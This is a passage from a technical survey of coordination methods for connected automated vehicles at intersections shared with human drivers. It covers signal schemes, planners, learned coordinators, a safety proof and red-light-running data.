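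Traffic lights are still needed when virtual requests are made for HDVs. A CAV slows down when the coordinator rejects its request, but the driver of an HDV doesn't know that a request was made, so a red light is the obvious way to tell the driver to stop.

Under FCFS-Light, HDVs waiting at a red light block the CAVs behind them, which could otherwise have crossed. Au, Zhang and Stone (2015) address this in *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* with SemiAIM, a protocol that gives reservations to partly automated cars, whose drivers make the request themselves. The simplest of the three kinds of car has only a communication device. The second also has cruise control, which holds a steady speed, and the third has adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front.

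The driver presses a button, and the car sends the request. When the coordinator approves it, an indicator lights up inside the car, and the driver presses a button again to hand over control. Au and colleagues included this second press so that the car would never surprise its driver by acting on its own. In a car with either form of cruise control, the driver steers while the car manages its speed. The driver can't make sharp turns this way, because making them accurately would require slowing down too much.

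The request tells the coordinator the type of car and where the driver wants to go. It can give a range of arrival times and speeds instead of exact values, and the coordinator can simulate the rest from its database of vehicle types. Au and colleagues expect experienced drivers to find the job easy, but they tested the protocol in simulation. *Persistent Human Control in a Reservation-Based Autonomous Intersection Protocol* objects that SemiAIM, like H-AIM and the original system, does not account for a person who keeps control of a semi-autonomous car while approaching and crossing. SemiAIM does leave the steering to the driver, but assumes the driver will hold the wheel at a suitable angle all the way across.

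### CAVs that hold back the cars behind them

A coordinator can also control an HDV indirectly, by controlling the CAV in front of it. In *Mixed-Traffic Intersection Management Utilizing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles as Traffic Regulators*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) schedule vehicles this way at an intersection without signals, where overtaking is prohibited.

In one example, CAV A has HDV E behind it, while CAVs B, C and D are waiting on other approaches. In the simpler of two models, only one vehicle may enter at a time. The next can follow after one second, or after three if an HDV is at the front of any lane, because nobody can be sure what its driver will do. If all five are ready and A enters first, E waits at the front of its lane while the others go, so B, C, D and E enter after 3, 6, 9 and 12 seconds. If A instead waits for the other CAVs to enter, keeping E behind it,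 B, C and D enter after 0, 1 and 2 seconds, A after 3 and E after 6.

Some of this gain is uncertain. If E's driver followed A across, the last vehicle would also enter after 6 seconds, though B, C and D would have waited longer. The method requires the coordinator to know where each HDV is in its lane and roughly when it will arrive. Drivers need to do nothing new except stay behind a car that may be waiting for no visible reason. In the experiments, the CAVs waited longer than the HDVs.

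### The white phase

Researchers at North Carolina State University propose a new signal, the white phase, to tell drivers when CAVs are leading the vehicles behind them through the intersection. While it is on, drivers follow the vehicle in front, stopping if it stops, and may not change lanes to pass it.

The most detailed account is Niroumand's 2023 dissertation, *Joint Traffic Signal and CAV Trajectory Optimization for Mixed-autonomy Traffic Streams*. Each CAV forms a group with the HDVs behind it, and the system schedules these groups. Groups on conflicting paths must stay at least 40 feet (12 m) apart. When there are too few CAVs to lead all the HDVs, the signal goes back to green, yellow and red.

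The fastest version of the method tries every feasible signal plan in turn. For each plan, it works out a trajectory for each CAV as follows:

1. Accelerate the CAV to its maximum speed, and use a car-following model to estimate how the HDVs behind it will move.
2. Check for collisions and for anyone running a red light. If there is a problem, work backwards from that moment, removing acceleration and then adding braking until the problem is gone.
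3. If braking isn't enough, discard the signal plan. Otherwise, put acceleration back wherever it is safe.

The calculation took at most 37 milliseconds, and the system repeats it every half second. In the heaviest traffic Niroumand tested with this version, the white phase did not appear until half the vehicles were CAVs, and it became the main phase only when the share of CAVs was above 70 percent.

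The system needs the position and speed of every vehicle, and Niroumand assumes that the HDVs are connected and transmit both. Ghosh and Parisini (2022) criticize this assumption because a traffic controller can't normally communicate with HDVs. Roadside perception might supply the same data, though less reliably. In the dissertation, Niroumand also assumes that CAVs carry out their accelerations exactly, and leaves out communication delays and cyberattacks.

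It is less clear whether drivers would obey the signal. In the simulations, a formula moves the HDVs, so they always obey it. The fastest version gives human drivers a reaction time of one second, but Ali Hajbabaie, who co-supervised the dissertation, described an allowance of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds in Traffic Technology Today's *In depth analysis the fourth white traffic light concept*. At the simulation's top speed of about 12 m/s, a vehicle would travel 6 to 18 m in the extra time, which is a lot when the required distance between conflicting groups is 12 m.

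The instruction to follow the vehicle in front also doesn't cover a driver with nobody ahead. Hajbabaie proposes ending the white phase and returning to the ordinary colours if the gap between a CAV and the HDV behind it grows too long. By then the HDV's driver may be close to the stop line, with little time to react.

In 2023 the team planned to test drivers' reactions in a driving simulator next, but no results appear to have been published by late 2026. Hajbabaie expected educating the public to be the greatest challenge. His colleague Leila Hajibabai told Traffic Technology Today that "white" was only a working name and that the team would rather add a new symbol to existing signals than a new colour. A later study announced by NC State University extends the method to pedestrians, who have no vehicle to follow.

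Much of the other recent work keeps the usual meaning of the colours and plans signal timing together with CAV trajectories. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) describes a common two-level method, in which one level sets the signal phases and the other finds trajectories to suit them. This method can become slow to compute as the number of vehicles grows. In *Adaptive Signalized Intersection Control in Mixed Traffic Environment of Connected Vehicles* (2023), Oh, Chen and colleagues calculate in advance which starting positions and speeds could bring a vehicle into the conflict zone, and their controller uses the stored results to keep two vehicles from reaching it at the same time. According to Tzortzoglou (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic*, most of the literature still adjusts either the lights or the vehicles' speeds, and only a few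 studies control both at once. *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (2026) adds route choice to the joint problem.

### A green light behind a refused CAV

At the crossing with five vehicles, the van is behind the CAV from the south. Suppose their light is green but the coordinator has refused the CAV's request. The van's driver is allowed to go but is blocked by the stationary CAV, and may lose patience and try to get round it.

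FCFS-Light's simplest rule avoids this problem by confirming every CAV that will arrive on green. A CAV that the coordinator refused during the red might still be waiting at the line when the light changes, but it can request permission again within half a second, so it should get it almost immediately. Only a lost message would delay it longer. Designs that fit a CAV's trajectory to the ordinary signal colours should also avoid the problem, as long as the CAV needs no permission beyond the green light.

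H-AIM is more exposed, because a CAV with a green light can still fail the check against active trajectories. In Sharon and Stone's example, a CAV in the middle lane requests a right turn while human drivers in the right-hand lane are allowed to go straight. As long as HDVs keep arriving in that lane, the coordinator refuses the request, and the vehicles behind the CAV are stuck at a green light. If one of them is an HDV, its path counts as active, so cross-traffic has to avoid a path that the HDV can't reach.

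Sharon and Stone choose the turning rules so that no path open to a CAV crosses a path open to an HDV from the same approach. For example, if human drivers in the right-hand lane may only turn right, a CAV beside them can turn right at the same time without crossing their path. They found that combinations of rules without this property were never worth using. Their signal plan also allows left turns only while a single approach has a green, so a CAV turning left never has to wait for oncoming HDVs.

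These rules don't prevent every refusal. While the lane from the south is empty, H-AIM might let a CAV from the east cross that lane's path. If the CAV from the south then arrives with the van behind it, both have to wait for the CAV from the east to clear their path. This delay should be short, because H-AIM approves entries no more than 3.5 seconds ahead.

With virtual requests, the result depends on how the coordinator runs the lights. It can take the van behind the CAV into account, so it could keep the lane at red until it had approved both vehicles. A fixed signal cycle that ignored the reservations would regularly produce the mismatch.

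SemiAIM mostly helps with the reverse problem, in which a CAV is stuck behind a human driver at a red light. If the car in front of the van were only partly automated, its driver could presumably ignore the dashboard indicator and drive through on green like any other driver.

Chen and colleagues' method deliberately uses stationary CAVs to block the HDVs behind them, and a ban on overtaking keeps those HDVs from disrupting the plan. The intersection has no traffic lights, so drivers don't see a green light while they wait. At an ordinary signal, the same method would routinely leave drivers stuck behind a stationary CAV at a green light.

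The white phase removes the contradiction because it no longer gives the driver separate permission to go. The van's driver would see white instead of green and would have to wait for as long as the CAV did.

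## How can it work where there are no traffic lights?

Without traffic lights, a coordinator has no direct way to tell human drivers to stop or go. They follow the ordinary right-of-way rules, which might require drivers on a side road to give way to those on a main road, or drivers turning left to give way to oncoming traffic. The coordinator can still change the order in which CAVs cross by asking a CAV that has right of way over another to slow down a little and let the other go first.

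In *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, Mertens and Buchholz (2025) describe a planner that coordinates CAVs at intersections, at roundabouts and where a road narrows. Their group at Ulm University designed it for roads where most vehicles may be HDVs, and has driven an earlier version in public traffic. Each decision sets which of two CAVs goes first. The planner sends nothing to HDVs, but it has to predict how their drivers will react.

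### One planning cycle

The planner starts a new cycle every 200 milliseconds. Suppose the crossing with five vehicles has no lights and the north–south road has priority. The CAV from the north is turning left, so it would normally wait for the CAV from the south and then for the van behind it.

At the start of each cycle, roadside sensors scan an area about 100 m across. A nearby server combines their data with the positions and routes that the CAVs report, and the planner matches every vehicle to a lane on its map. For an HDV, whose route is unknown, the planner assumes the route that conflicts most with other traffic. Here it would plan for the car from the east to turn left, across the paths of all three CAVs.

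Next, the planner lists possible manoeuvres. Each is a set of priority pairs, and each pair specifies which of two CAVs goes first. Starting from its choice in the previous cycle, the planner tries removing a pair, reversing one, adding one or more, or dropping the manoeuvre. It considers at most 100 options. In this example, only the CAVs from the north and south have conflicting paths, so there are three options: north first, south first, or no manoeuvre.

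For each option, the planner predicts the next 12 seconds of traffic. During the first second of the prediction, the CAVs still follow the old plan, because new instructions take time to calculate and deliver. The planner discards any option that leads to a predicted collision or in which the CAVs fail to cross in the intended order. It then compares the rest by the time they would cost. For a vehicle with speed v on a road with speed limit v_max, the time lost is

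∫ (1 − v/v_max) dt

A vehicle that stands still for five seconds loses five seconds, and one that drives at 80 percent of the limit for four seconds loses 0.8 seconds. The planner adds up the losses of all vehicles, including human-driven ones. It gives more weight to vehicles that have been waiting, and one that has spent 10 seconds below 10 km/h counts double. Otherwise the planner might leave one vehicle waiting indefinitely to benefit the rest.

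Suppose the CAV from the north would have to stand still for five seconds under the ordinary rules. If it went first, the CAV from the south and the van would each lose 0.8 seconds. The planner also adds a one-second penalty for each pair of vehicles whose order would change, which makes it less likely to switch back and forth. The CAV from the north would go ahead of two vehicles, so the total is 1.6 seconds of delay plus 2 seconds of penalties, or 3.6 seconds. This is less than five, so the planner lets it go first.

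Finally, the planner converts its choice into times. If it predicts that the CAV from the north will clear the shared conflict zone 3.4 seconds from now, it instructs that CAV to leave the zone by then and the CAV from the south not to enter before then. Each CAV otherwise controls its own speed. Both time limits are the same, so this step adds no buffer between the vehicles. Any margin has to come from the size of the zone on the map and from how the CAVs drive.

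The planner also indicates to each CAV which other CAVs will not cross or join its path. The CAV from the west therefore doesn't have to give way to the other two.

A CAV may reject its instructions, as the one from the south might if the van were too close behind for it to slow down safely. The planner then aborts the manoeuvre for every vehicle and looks for another. Until it finds one, the ordinary rules apply and the CAV from the north has to wait. This is cautious, but it means one refusal can also cancel an unrelated swap between other CAVs.

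### Predicting what drivers will do

When the CAV from the south slows down, a gap opens in front of it. The driver from the east cannot know that this gap is meant for the CAV turning left, and might take it.

Mertens and Buchholz predict such decisions with a small neural network, a program that learns a pattern from examples. The network estimates whether a driver who should give way will enter the conflict zone ahead of an approaching vehicle. It uses both vehicles' speeds, the distance the driver must cover to clear the zone, and the other vehicle's distance from the zone. A second network then predicts how hard the driver will accelerate or brake. The training data came from drone recordings of more than an hour of traffic at each of four intersections and five roundabouts.

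| | Intersections | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the crossing order predicted correctly | 84.4% | 77.8% |
| Typical position error after 10 seconds | 16.5 m | 20.9 m |
| Same error with a standard car-following formula for acceleration | 17.5 m | 30.5 m |

The predicted order was therefore wrong in about one in six intersection scenes and more than one in five roundabout scenes. A car travelling at 10 m/s takes 1.65 seconds to cover 16.5 m, so these predictions are much too imprecise to guide a CAV through a one-second gap ten seconds in advance.

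Most of these errors should cause delays rather than crashes, because the planner uses the predictions mainly to choose between manoeuvres and each CAV remains responsible for its own trajectory. The planner also has 50 chances in ten seconds to correct its plan, so it can cancel a manoeuvre that turns out to be pointless.

A driver's unexpected move is more dangerous when the CAV is already close to the conflict zone. Suppose a driver pulls out when a CAV travelling at 10 m/s is 10 m away from it. Braking at 6 m/s², the CAV needs about 8.3 m to stop, which leaves it 0.17 seconds to react. That is less than one planning cycle, so only the CAV's own sensors and brakes could prevent a collision.

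Assuming the most conflicting turn doesn't remove this risk, because the assumption accounts for the path a car might take but not its timing. A driver turning left usually slows down, while one going straight may reach the conflict zone sooner than predicted.

The accuracy figures also come from ordinary traffic. In *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Klimke, Völz and Buchholz point out that human drivers rarely, if ever, perform cooperative manoeuvres of this kind, so there are hardly any recordings to learn from. Drivers may react differently when a car on the main road gives way for no visible reason.

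### Testing the Ulm planner

Mertens and Buchholz tested the planner in 316 one-minute simulated scenarios, using maps of real intersections, roundabouts and a road narrowing. They ran every scenario with 11 different CAV shares and five methods, one of which had no coordination, for a total of about 290 hours of simulated traffic. No scenario had more than 10 vehicles at once, though vehicles that left the scene re-entered it to keep traffic dense.

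To measure safety, they classed an encounter as critical if less than one second passed between one vehicle leaving a conflict zone and the next entering it. At a CAV share of 40 percent, 0.2 percent of encounters were critical without coordination and 0.1 percent with it. When every vehicle was a CAV, critical encounters fell from 0.3 percent to 0.0 percent with either version of the planner. Waiting times also fell, so the planner didn't save time by having vehicles pass each other more closely.

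The test shows that the planner's instructions don't create close encounters among well-behaved vehicles. But it covered only 316 minutes of traffic for each method and CAV share, or about 6,200 crossings at the rate recorded for 40 percent CAVs, and real collisions are far too rare to measure in a sample of that size.

The simulated drivers were also unusually careful. Every 50 milliseconds, the simulator gave each HDV the fastest path that obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions. Drivers in many real intersection crashes fail to look properly, but the simulated drivers could not make this mistake.

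Mertens and Buchholz excluded from their results the roughly 190 runs (about 1.1 percent) that ended in a software crash or a timeout. They attribute most of these failures to parts of the prototype other than the manoeuvre planner, so the excluded runs don't represent hidden collisions. Excluding them still leaves a gap in the safety evidence, because on a real road a CAV whose software had crashed would still be in the traffic.

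The planner also exceeded its 200-millisecond limit at least once in 13.3 percent of scenarios, even with so few vehicles. The previous manoeuvre then stays in force for another cycle, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m. A single overrun therefore matters little unless a driver has just done something unexpected, but several in a row in heavy traffic would be more serious.

A faster version of the planner never took more than 50 milliseconds. It gives each CAV an urgency score based on its speed, its distance from the conflict zone, and the number of vehicles ahead of and behind it. The more urgent CAV in each conflicting pair goes first. The faster version's efficiency gains were slightly smaller, and Mertens and Buchholz suggest switching to a simpler method of this kind when there are many vehicles.

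### Learning to coordinate by trial and error

The Ulm planner uses machine learning to predict what drivers will do, but it compares manoeuvres explicitly. Klimke and colleagues trained a neural network to do the coordinator's whole job, taking in the current traffic and directly producing an acceleration for every CAV.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score rewarded speed and penalised collisions, close approaches and harsh acceleration. The program is a graph neural network, which represents each vehicle as a point and links two vehicles if they are on the same path or their paths conflict. It doesn't link two human-driven vehicles, because the coordinator can't control either of them.

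An HDV with an unknown destination has links for every turn it might make. The car from the east would be linked to all three CAVs. Once it had crossed a quarter of the intersection, the simulation would treat its direction as known and remove the links that no longer applied.

The training began with connected automated vehicles only, then gradually added human-driven vehicles until they made up half the traffic. Starting with human drivers alone gave no benefit because the simulated drivers didn't collide, so the network had no crashes to learn from.

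The scoring system initially let the network score well by stopping CAVs far from the intersection and letting HDVs cross an empty junction. This would have badly disrupted the main road every time an HDV appeared on the side road. Klimke and colleagues added a penalty for a CAV that stops far from the line with no vehicle in front of it. They found this flaw because it was easy to see, but one that appeared only in rare traffic situations would be harder to notice.

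To make the simulation more realistic, they added measurement errors based on recordings from a test site in Ulm. Their noise model implies typical errors of about half a metre in each direction and 0.7 m/s in speed. They compared the network with a simpler method that lets the nearest CAV go first as long as this respects HDVs' priority.

| Collision rate | Learned coordinator | Nearest CAV first |
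|---|---|---|
| With perfect measurements | 0.083% | 0.028% |
| With realistic errors | 0.091% | 0.376% |

The network handled poor measurements much better, but neither collision rate would be acceptable on a road. If the rates are per vehicle, 0.091 percent is one collision for every 1,100 vehicles, and a busy intersection can handle that many in an hour. Klimke and colleagues expect the remaining cases not to cause serious problems in practice, because a separate check would test each plan before any vehicle carried it out. Safety would then depend on that check, which they did not include in these tests. The check would also need its own prediction of what the HDVs would do.

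### Searching for a better order

*Optimal Coordination Methods for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Faris, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, takes the more traditional approach of treating the crossing order as an optimisation problem. The method searches for the order that lets CAVs stay close to their preferred speeds with little acceleration or braking.

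As in the white-phase system, each CAV leads the HDVs behind it, and the coordinator schedules the whole group. To avoid having to predict which way the HDVs will turn, the coordinator gives each group exclusive use of the entire centre of the intersection. However, at the crossing with five vehicles, the CAVs from the south and west could then no longer cross together.

The thesis uses a very simple rule to predict an HDV's speed. It assumes that the vehicle will keep its current speed if the driver isn't braking, and will brake as hard as it can if the driver is. This is cautious about a driver who slows down but makes no allowance for one who speeds up.

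Calculating the exact best crossing order takes far too long for real-time use. *Optimization-based Heuristic for Vehicle Dynamic Coordination in Mixed Traffic Intersections* (Faris, Zanon and Falcone, 2024) reports a test on a laptop with three connected automated vehicles and two human-driven vehicles. The full calculation took up to 234 seconds for a single decision and a simplified form took up to 157 seconds, while the simulated traffic advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds.

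They therefore developed a shortcut that starts with a good order and changes it only when necessary. At each step, the program checks whether any group that follows a group containing an HDV is likely to come too close to it. If the same problem appears in three consecutive checks, the program compares the current order with one in which the two groups are swapped, and keeps the better one. This took at most 1.14 seconds in the same test. When the researchers added an HDV with no CAV in front of it, the shortcut took up to 1.8 seconds and the simplified exact calculation took up to 753 seconds.

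The shortcut is a great improvement, but a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 25 m in 1.8 seconds. Faris later developed a version that estimates the costs, which ran about 4 to 10 times faster than calculating them in full. Faster hardware and software would presumably help too.

The shortcut also looks only 2.6 or 3.5 seconds ahead, compared with 12 seconds for the Ulm planner. This matters for safety because a vehicle at 50 km/h needs 4.6 seconds to stop at the braking limit of 3 m/s² used in the simulations, so the plan ends before the vehicle could have stopped.

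The coordinator can also break its own rule about the distance between groups. A strict rule would leave the program with no answer if two groups were already too close, so Faris and colleagues allow violations but penalize them heavily. In the test with five vehicles, the shortcut fell as much as 12.6 m short of the required distance. This doesn't necessarily mean a near miss, because the rule applies from 13 m before the conflict zone to 8 m beyond it. Faris and colleagues judged the simplified exact method's smaller violation, 3.3 m, to be safe in practice because it occurred before the vehicles reached the zone. But a coordinator that only penalizes violations can't guarantee that vehicles will keep a safe distance.

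### On an unfamiliar intersection

The learned coordinator's performance could drop most at an intersection it was not trained on. *An Enhanced Graph Representation for Machine Learning Based Automatic Intersection Management* (2022), by Klimke, Gerigk and colleagues, describes an earlier version for fully automated traffic. The researchers trained a separate network on each of four intersection layouts of increasing size, then tested every network on all four.

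Networks generally had more collisions on intersections larger than the one they were trained on. The hardest feature seemed to be a lane that splits in two, which the smaller layouts didn't have. A network trained on the second-largest layout managed the largest one with almost no collisions, and moving to a smaller intersection caused little trouble. Training on the most complicated layout available would therefore make sense, though it wouldn't prepare a network for a feature missing from all the training layouts.

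Traffic flow alone can be a misleading measure. A network trained on a medium intersection achieved very high flow on the largest one, but it also caused many collisions. The researchers suggest that the crashes may have removed the most difficult situations from the simulation.

The Ulm planner needs a map of each new site, but its method of comparing manoeuvres stays the same. Its predictions are less certain to transfer. An earlier version, which Mertens and Buchholz trained for a single site, had a position error of 14 m after 10 seconds, compared with 16.5 and 20.9 m for the version that covers nine sites. The newer figures come from the nine sites that supplied the training data, so they don't show how accurate the predictions would be elsewhere. If drivers at a new intersection took smaller gaps than predicted, the planner would probably choose poor manoeuvres and have to cancel more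 of them.

The Chalmers method has no network to retrain and needs only the position of the conflict zone and the limits of the vehicles, so an unfamiliar layout should mostly just reduce its efficiency. But Faris tested it only on a symmetrical crossing with one lane in each direction. At a large intersection, reserving the whole centre for one group would waste far more space, and dividing it into several zones would bring back the problem of unknown turns.

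### With an odd driver

All three approaches were developed with fairly predictable drivers. Klimke and colleagues trained their network with a standard car-following formula and tested it with a more realistic version that includes some randomness. Faris and colleagues added random variation to their drivers' acceleration. They also required every CAV to let an HDV cross first when it had no CAV in front of it, so everyone would have to wait if the HDV's driver hesitated.

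Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, argue that such formulas make coordination look safer and more efficient than it is. They say the usual car-following model in effect makes simulated human drivers cross in order of arrival, which real drivers often don't do. They used recordings from an intersection in Shanghai to model aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, then tested seven coordination methods with 100 trials at each share of connected and automated vehicles.

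At a CAV share of 37.5 percent, the six existing methods had collision rates of 5 to 23 percent, and the proposed method had a rate of 1 percent. With no human drivers, none of the seven methods had any collisions. One of the existing methods searches through possible crossing orders, much as the Chalmers work does. Its collision rate was 5 percent with 37.5 percent CAVs and 11 percent with 75 percent CAVs, so adding CAVs didn't reliably make it safer. With only 100 trials, though, the difference could be chance.

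Fang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much weight each HDV's driver gives to making progress and to avoiding conflicts. If a driver accelerates when the method predicted braking, it increases the weight on progress and plans for a more aggressive driver. In one simulation without these and other adjustments, an HDV kept accelerating and hit a CAV that was already in the intersection. With the adjustments, the method detected that the HDV wasn't slowing down and held back two CAVs to let it pass.

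The driver estimate's contribution is less clear. Fang and colleagues counted a trial as successful if there was no collision and every vehicle crossed within 40 seconds. Without the estimate, the success rate fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the CAV share. But it fell by 2 points even when every vehicle was a CAV and there were no human drivers to estimate, so some of the difference is probably noise. Zero collisions in 100 trials is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent.

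The Ulm planner was not among the seven methods, so these results don't carry over to it directly, but they suggest that its figure of 0.1 percent critical encounters depends partly on its simulated drivers being polite. Even Fang and colleagues' own method left less than a second between vehicles in 1.4 percent of encounters, although they measured the interval slightly differently and used other intersections.

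Learning about individual drivers also requires good data and enough time. Fang and colleagues assume that every vehicle, including each HDV, reports its exact position and speed by radio. A coordinator that relied on roadside perception would have noisier measurements. In their simulations, vehicles started 30 to 50 m from the stop line at 6 to 10 m/s, so the method had roughly three to eight seconds to observe each driver if speeds stayed about the same. A driver who approached normally and then pulled out at the last moment would give the method almost no warning.

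## Can safety be proved when some drivers are human?

A simulation can show that collisions are rare among the drivers it includes, while a proof can rule them out for every driver who stays within stated limits. The proof's value depends on whether real drivers do. *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) gives such a proof for an intersection where human-driven vehicles follow traffic lights and connected automated vehicles request permission from the coordinator to cross.

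The proof starts with an empty intersection and divides time into short slots. A CAV can change its speed only at the start of a slot, whereas a human driver can do so at any moment. According to the theorem, all vehicles stay safe forever if four conditions hold:

1. Human drivers keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, obey the lights and signal their turns.
2. Every CAV always has a braking plan that would keep it from hitting the vehicle in front. If it has no permission to cross, the plan must also stop it before the line.
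3. The coordinator never gives permission to two vehicles whose paths conflict. It also protects the path of any HDV that may be unable to stop.
4. The lights match these permissions, so a path has a green or amber (yellow) light only while all conflicting paths have red.

Safe following prevents rear-end collisions, and conflict-free permissions prevent collisions between crossing vehicles. If a CAV starts a time slot far enough back to stop, braking as hard as its limit allows during that slot will leave it far enough back at the end. It therefore has at least one safe option in every slot.

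### Stopping distance and the amber light

The proof relies on a formula for the distance that a human driver needs to stop. If the car's speed is v, its braking rate is b, the speed limit is v_max, the driver's reaction time is T and the fixed gap is s, the distance is

v²/(2b) + v_max T + s

For example, suppose a car is travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s², and has a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car travels 22.5 m before the driver reacts and 18.75 m while braking. Adding a fixed gap of 5 m, which allows for the length of a car, brings the total to 46.25 m. On a slippery road that allowed braking of only 3 m/s², the total would be 65 m.

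The reaction term uses the speed limit instead of the car's actual speed, presumably because a driver might accelerate before reacting. The formula is therefore very conservative for slow cars, giving 29.6 m for a car travelling at 5 m/s and 27.5 m for one standing still.

The formula also determines how long the amber light must last. Under Liu, Hsieh and Kumar's rules, the light can't turn red while an HDV on that path is too close to stop. A driver 46 m away who continues at 15 m/s takes 3.1 seconds to reach the line, so the amber must last at least that long. A driver 29 m away who continues at 5 m/s needs 5.8 seconds. Roadside sensors therefore have to extend the amber according to the distance and speed of approaching HDVs.

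The coordinator also keeps conflicting paths closed until a permitted vehicle has left the crossing, a protection that Dresner and Stone's version with a fixed yellow lacked.

However, a driver close to the line may stop on amber anyway. The formula still treats that stationary car as unable to stop, so under the rules as written the light could stay amber indefinitely. A working system would have to detect that the car had stopped.

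### One driver, three time slots

When the coordinator turns a light green for one HDV, the drivers behind it see the same green. Some of them may be too close to stop when the light changes, even though the coordinator had not planned for them to cross. Liu, Hsieh and Kumar call their vehicles "uncertain" HDVs. In every slot, the coordinator lists the HDVs that had a green light in the previous slot and are within stopping distance of the line. It then refuses any CAV whose path conflicts with one of theirs.

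Suppose each slot lasts half a second. The light for traffic from the east has been green for a car that has just left the crossing. The next car from the east is going straight at 15 m/s, and the CAV from the south needs to cross its path. The table shows how the rules, as printed, apply to this case.

| Slot | Distance from the line | Light in the previous slot | Is the driver on the list? | May the CAV cross? |
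|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | Green | Yes | No |
| 2 | 32.5 m | Amber | No | Yes |
| 3 | 25 m | Red | No | Yes |

In slot 1, the driver is within the 46.25 m stopping distance and goes on the list. The coordinator refuses the CAV and turns the light amber. In slot 2, the driver is even less able to stop but comes off the list, because the previous light was amber instead of green. The coordinator can now approve the CAV, and the light turns red. The driver enters the crossing 2.7 seconds after the start of slot 1 and leaves it after 4.3 seconds. If the CAV arrives in between, the two may collide.

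The printed argument therefore has a gap, unless another rule protects this driver. The step that gives HDVs permission to cross might do so, because a vehicle with permission keeps it until it leaves. But that step refers to a set of vehicles that the paper never defines. If the set includes all uncertain HDVs, the driver gets permission in slot 1 and the coordinator refuses the CAV until the crossing is clear. In that case the light also stays green, and a steady stream of cars less than 46 m apart could keep it green indefinitely.

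A simple repair would be to keep uncertain drivers on the list until they have left the crossing or stopped. The coordinator would then refuse the CAV in all three slots, and the amber would last until the driver reached the line. It seems sound, but it isn't in the paper, so the printed proof does not establish that the system is safe.

### Why a CAV has to brake like a human

A CAV can probably brake harder than a human driver would, but doing so can be dangerous when an HDV is behind it. Suppose the CAV from the south and the van behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s. The safe-following formula requires 27.5 m between their front bumpers, which leaves a 22.5 m gap if the CAV is 5 m long.

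If the CAV brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 18.75 m. The van then has 41.25 m, exactly the distance its driver needs to react and brake. If the CAV brakes at 9 m/s², it stops in 12.5 m, so the van has only 35 m and hits it.

Liu, Hsieh and Kumar therefore limit a CAV to human levels of braking whenever an HDV is behind it. They treat this CAV as a "virtual" HDV, so the limit also applies to a CAV in front of it, and so on up the line. A virtual HDV must also leave room for a human reaction time.

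This limit takes up a lot of road space. Two ordinary CAVs at the same speed need only the fixed 5 m between their positions, while a virtual HDV needs at least 27.5 m. At 15 m/s, the time between vehicles grows from 0.33 to 1.83 seconds. One van at the back can therefore lengthen the gaps throughout a string of CAVs. Gentler braking also increases the risk to pedestrians. If one stepped into the road, a CAV travelling at 15 m/s and limited to braking at 6 m/s² would need 6.25 m more to stop than one braking at 9 m/s². The theorem covers only vehicles, so it doesn't address the trade-off between these risks.

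The permissions are also less efficient than tile reservations. Each permission closes every conflicting path from approval until the vehicle leaves, even while the vehicle is still far away. With the numbers used here, CAVs must be able to contact the coordinator from at least 54.5 m away. A CAV approved at that distance would close the conflicting paths for 5.3 seconds, whereas the car in the tile example needed the shared tile for 0.67 seconds. Liu, Hsieh and Kumar report no simulations, so the total loss of capacity is unknown.

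### Do drivers meet the conditions?

Many drivers don't always obey traffic lights. In *Red light running*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, counts 1,086 deaths in crashes that involved red-light running in 2023. *National Stop on Red Week 2026* (2026), from the camera company Verra Mobility, gives newer totals of 1,119 deaths and more than 141,000 injuries in 2024. Its death figures, which it credits to IIHS, show a rise of nearly 60 percent since 2014. FHWA's figure of 1,272 deaths in 2022 is higher, but FHWA and IIHS may count differently, so deaths haven't necessarily fallen since then.

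Red-light violations are far more common than deaths. IIHS cites a 2003 analysis of 19 US intersections without red-light cameras, which found 3.2 violations per hour per intersection. At that rate, drivers would break the theorem's condition about 77 times a day at each intersection. The analysis is old, but in a 2023 survey, 27 percent of drivers admitted that in the past 30 days they had gone through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely.

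Most red-light violations happen just after the light turns red. Milligan (2026), in *The Potential Safety Benefits of a V2X-Enabled Red Light Running ADAS*, cites a study of intersections with cameras in which more than half occurred in the first half second of red, and 94.2 percent in the first two seconds. If the same pattern applied to a rate of 3.2 violations an hour, about one driver every five hours would enter more than two seconds after the light turned red.

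A coordinator could therefore avoid most of these conflicts by keeping the conflict zones closed for two more seconds after each change to red. With two changes in a 60-second cycle, this would take four seconds from every minute. A longer yellow should also help. In Philadelphia, according to IIHS, lengthening the yellow by about a second reduced violations by 36 percent, and adding cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96 percent.

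Drivers who enter much later are harder to protect against, and some of them may not have seen the light. Milligan reports on 166 red-light crashes from SHRP 2, a large US study that recorded people's everyday driving. In 52.4 percent, the driver was trying to beat the light, and in 31.3 percent the driver deliberately ignored it. The driver apparently didn't see the light in only 16.2 percent of the crashes, but in four of the six severe ones. Six crashes are too few to estimate that proportion reliably, but a longer amber wouldn't help a driver who never saw the light.

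Milligan estimates that in-car warnings based on signal timings sent by radio could prevent 855 US deaths a year, assuming that a warning could help drivers in 87 percent of serious red-light crashes. That percentage comes largely from the same six crashes.

The drivers most likely to run a red light may also need more than the assumed stopping distance. IIHS found that, in fatal crashes between vehicles, red-light runners were more likely than the other drivers to be speeding or impaired by alcohol. A driver travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds would need 88 m to stop, including the fixed gap, which is nearly twice the distance in the example.

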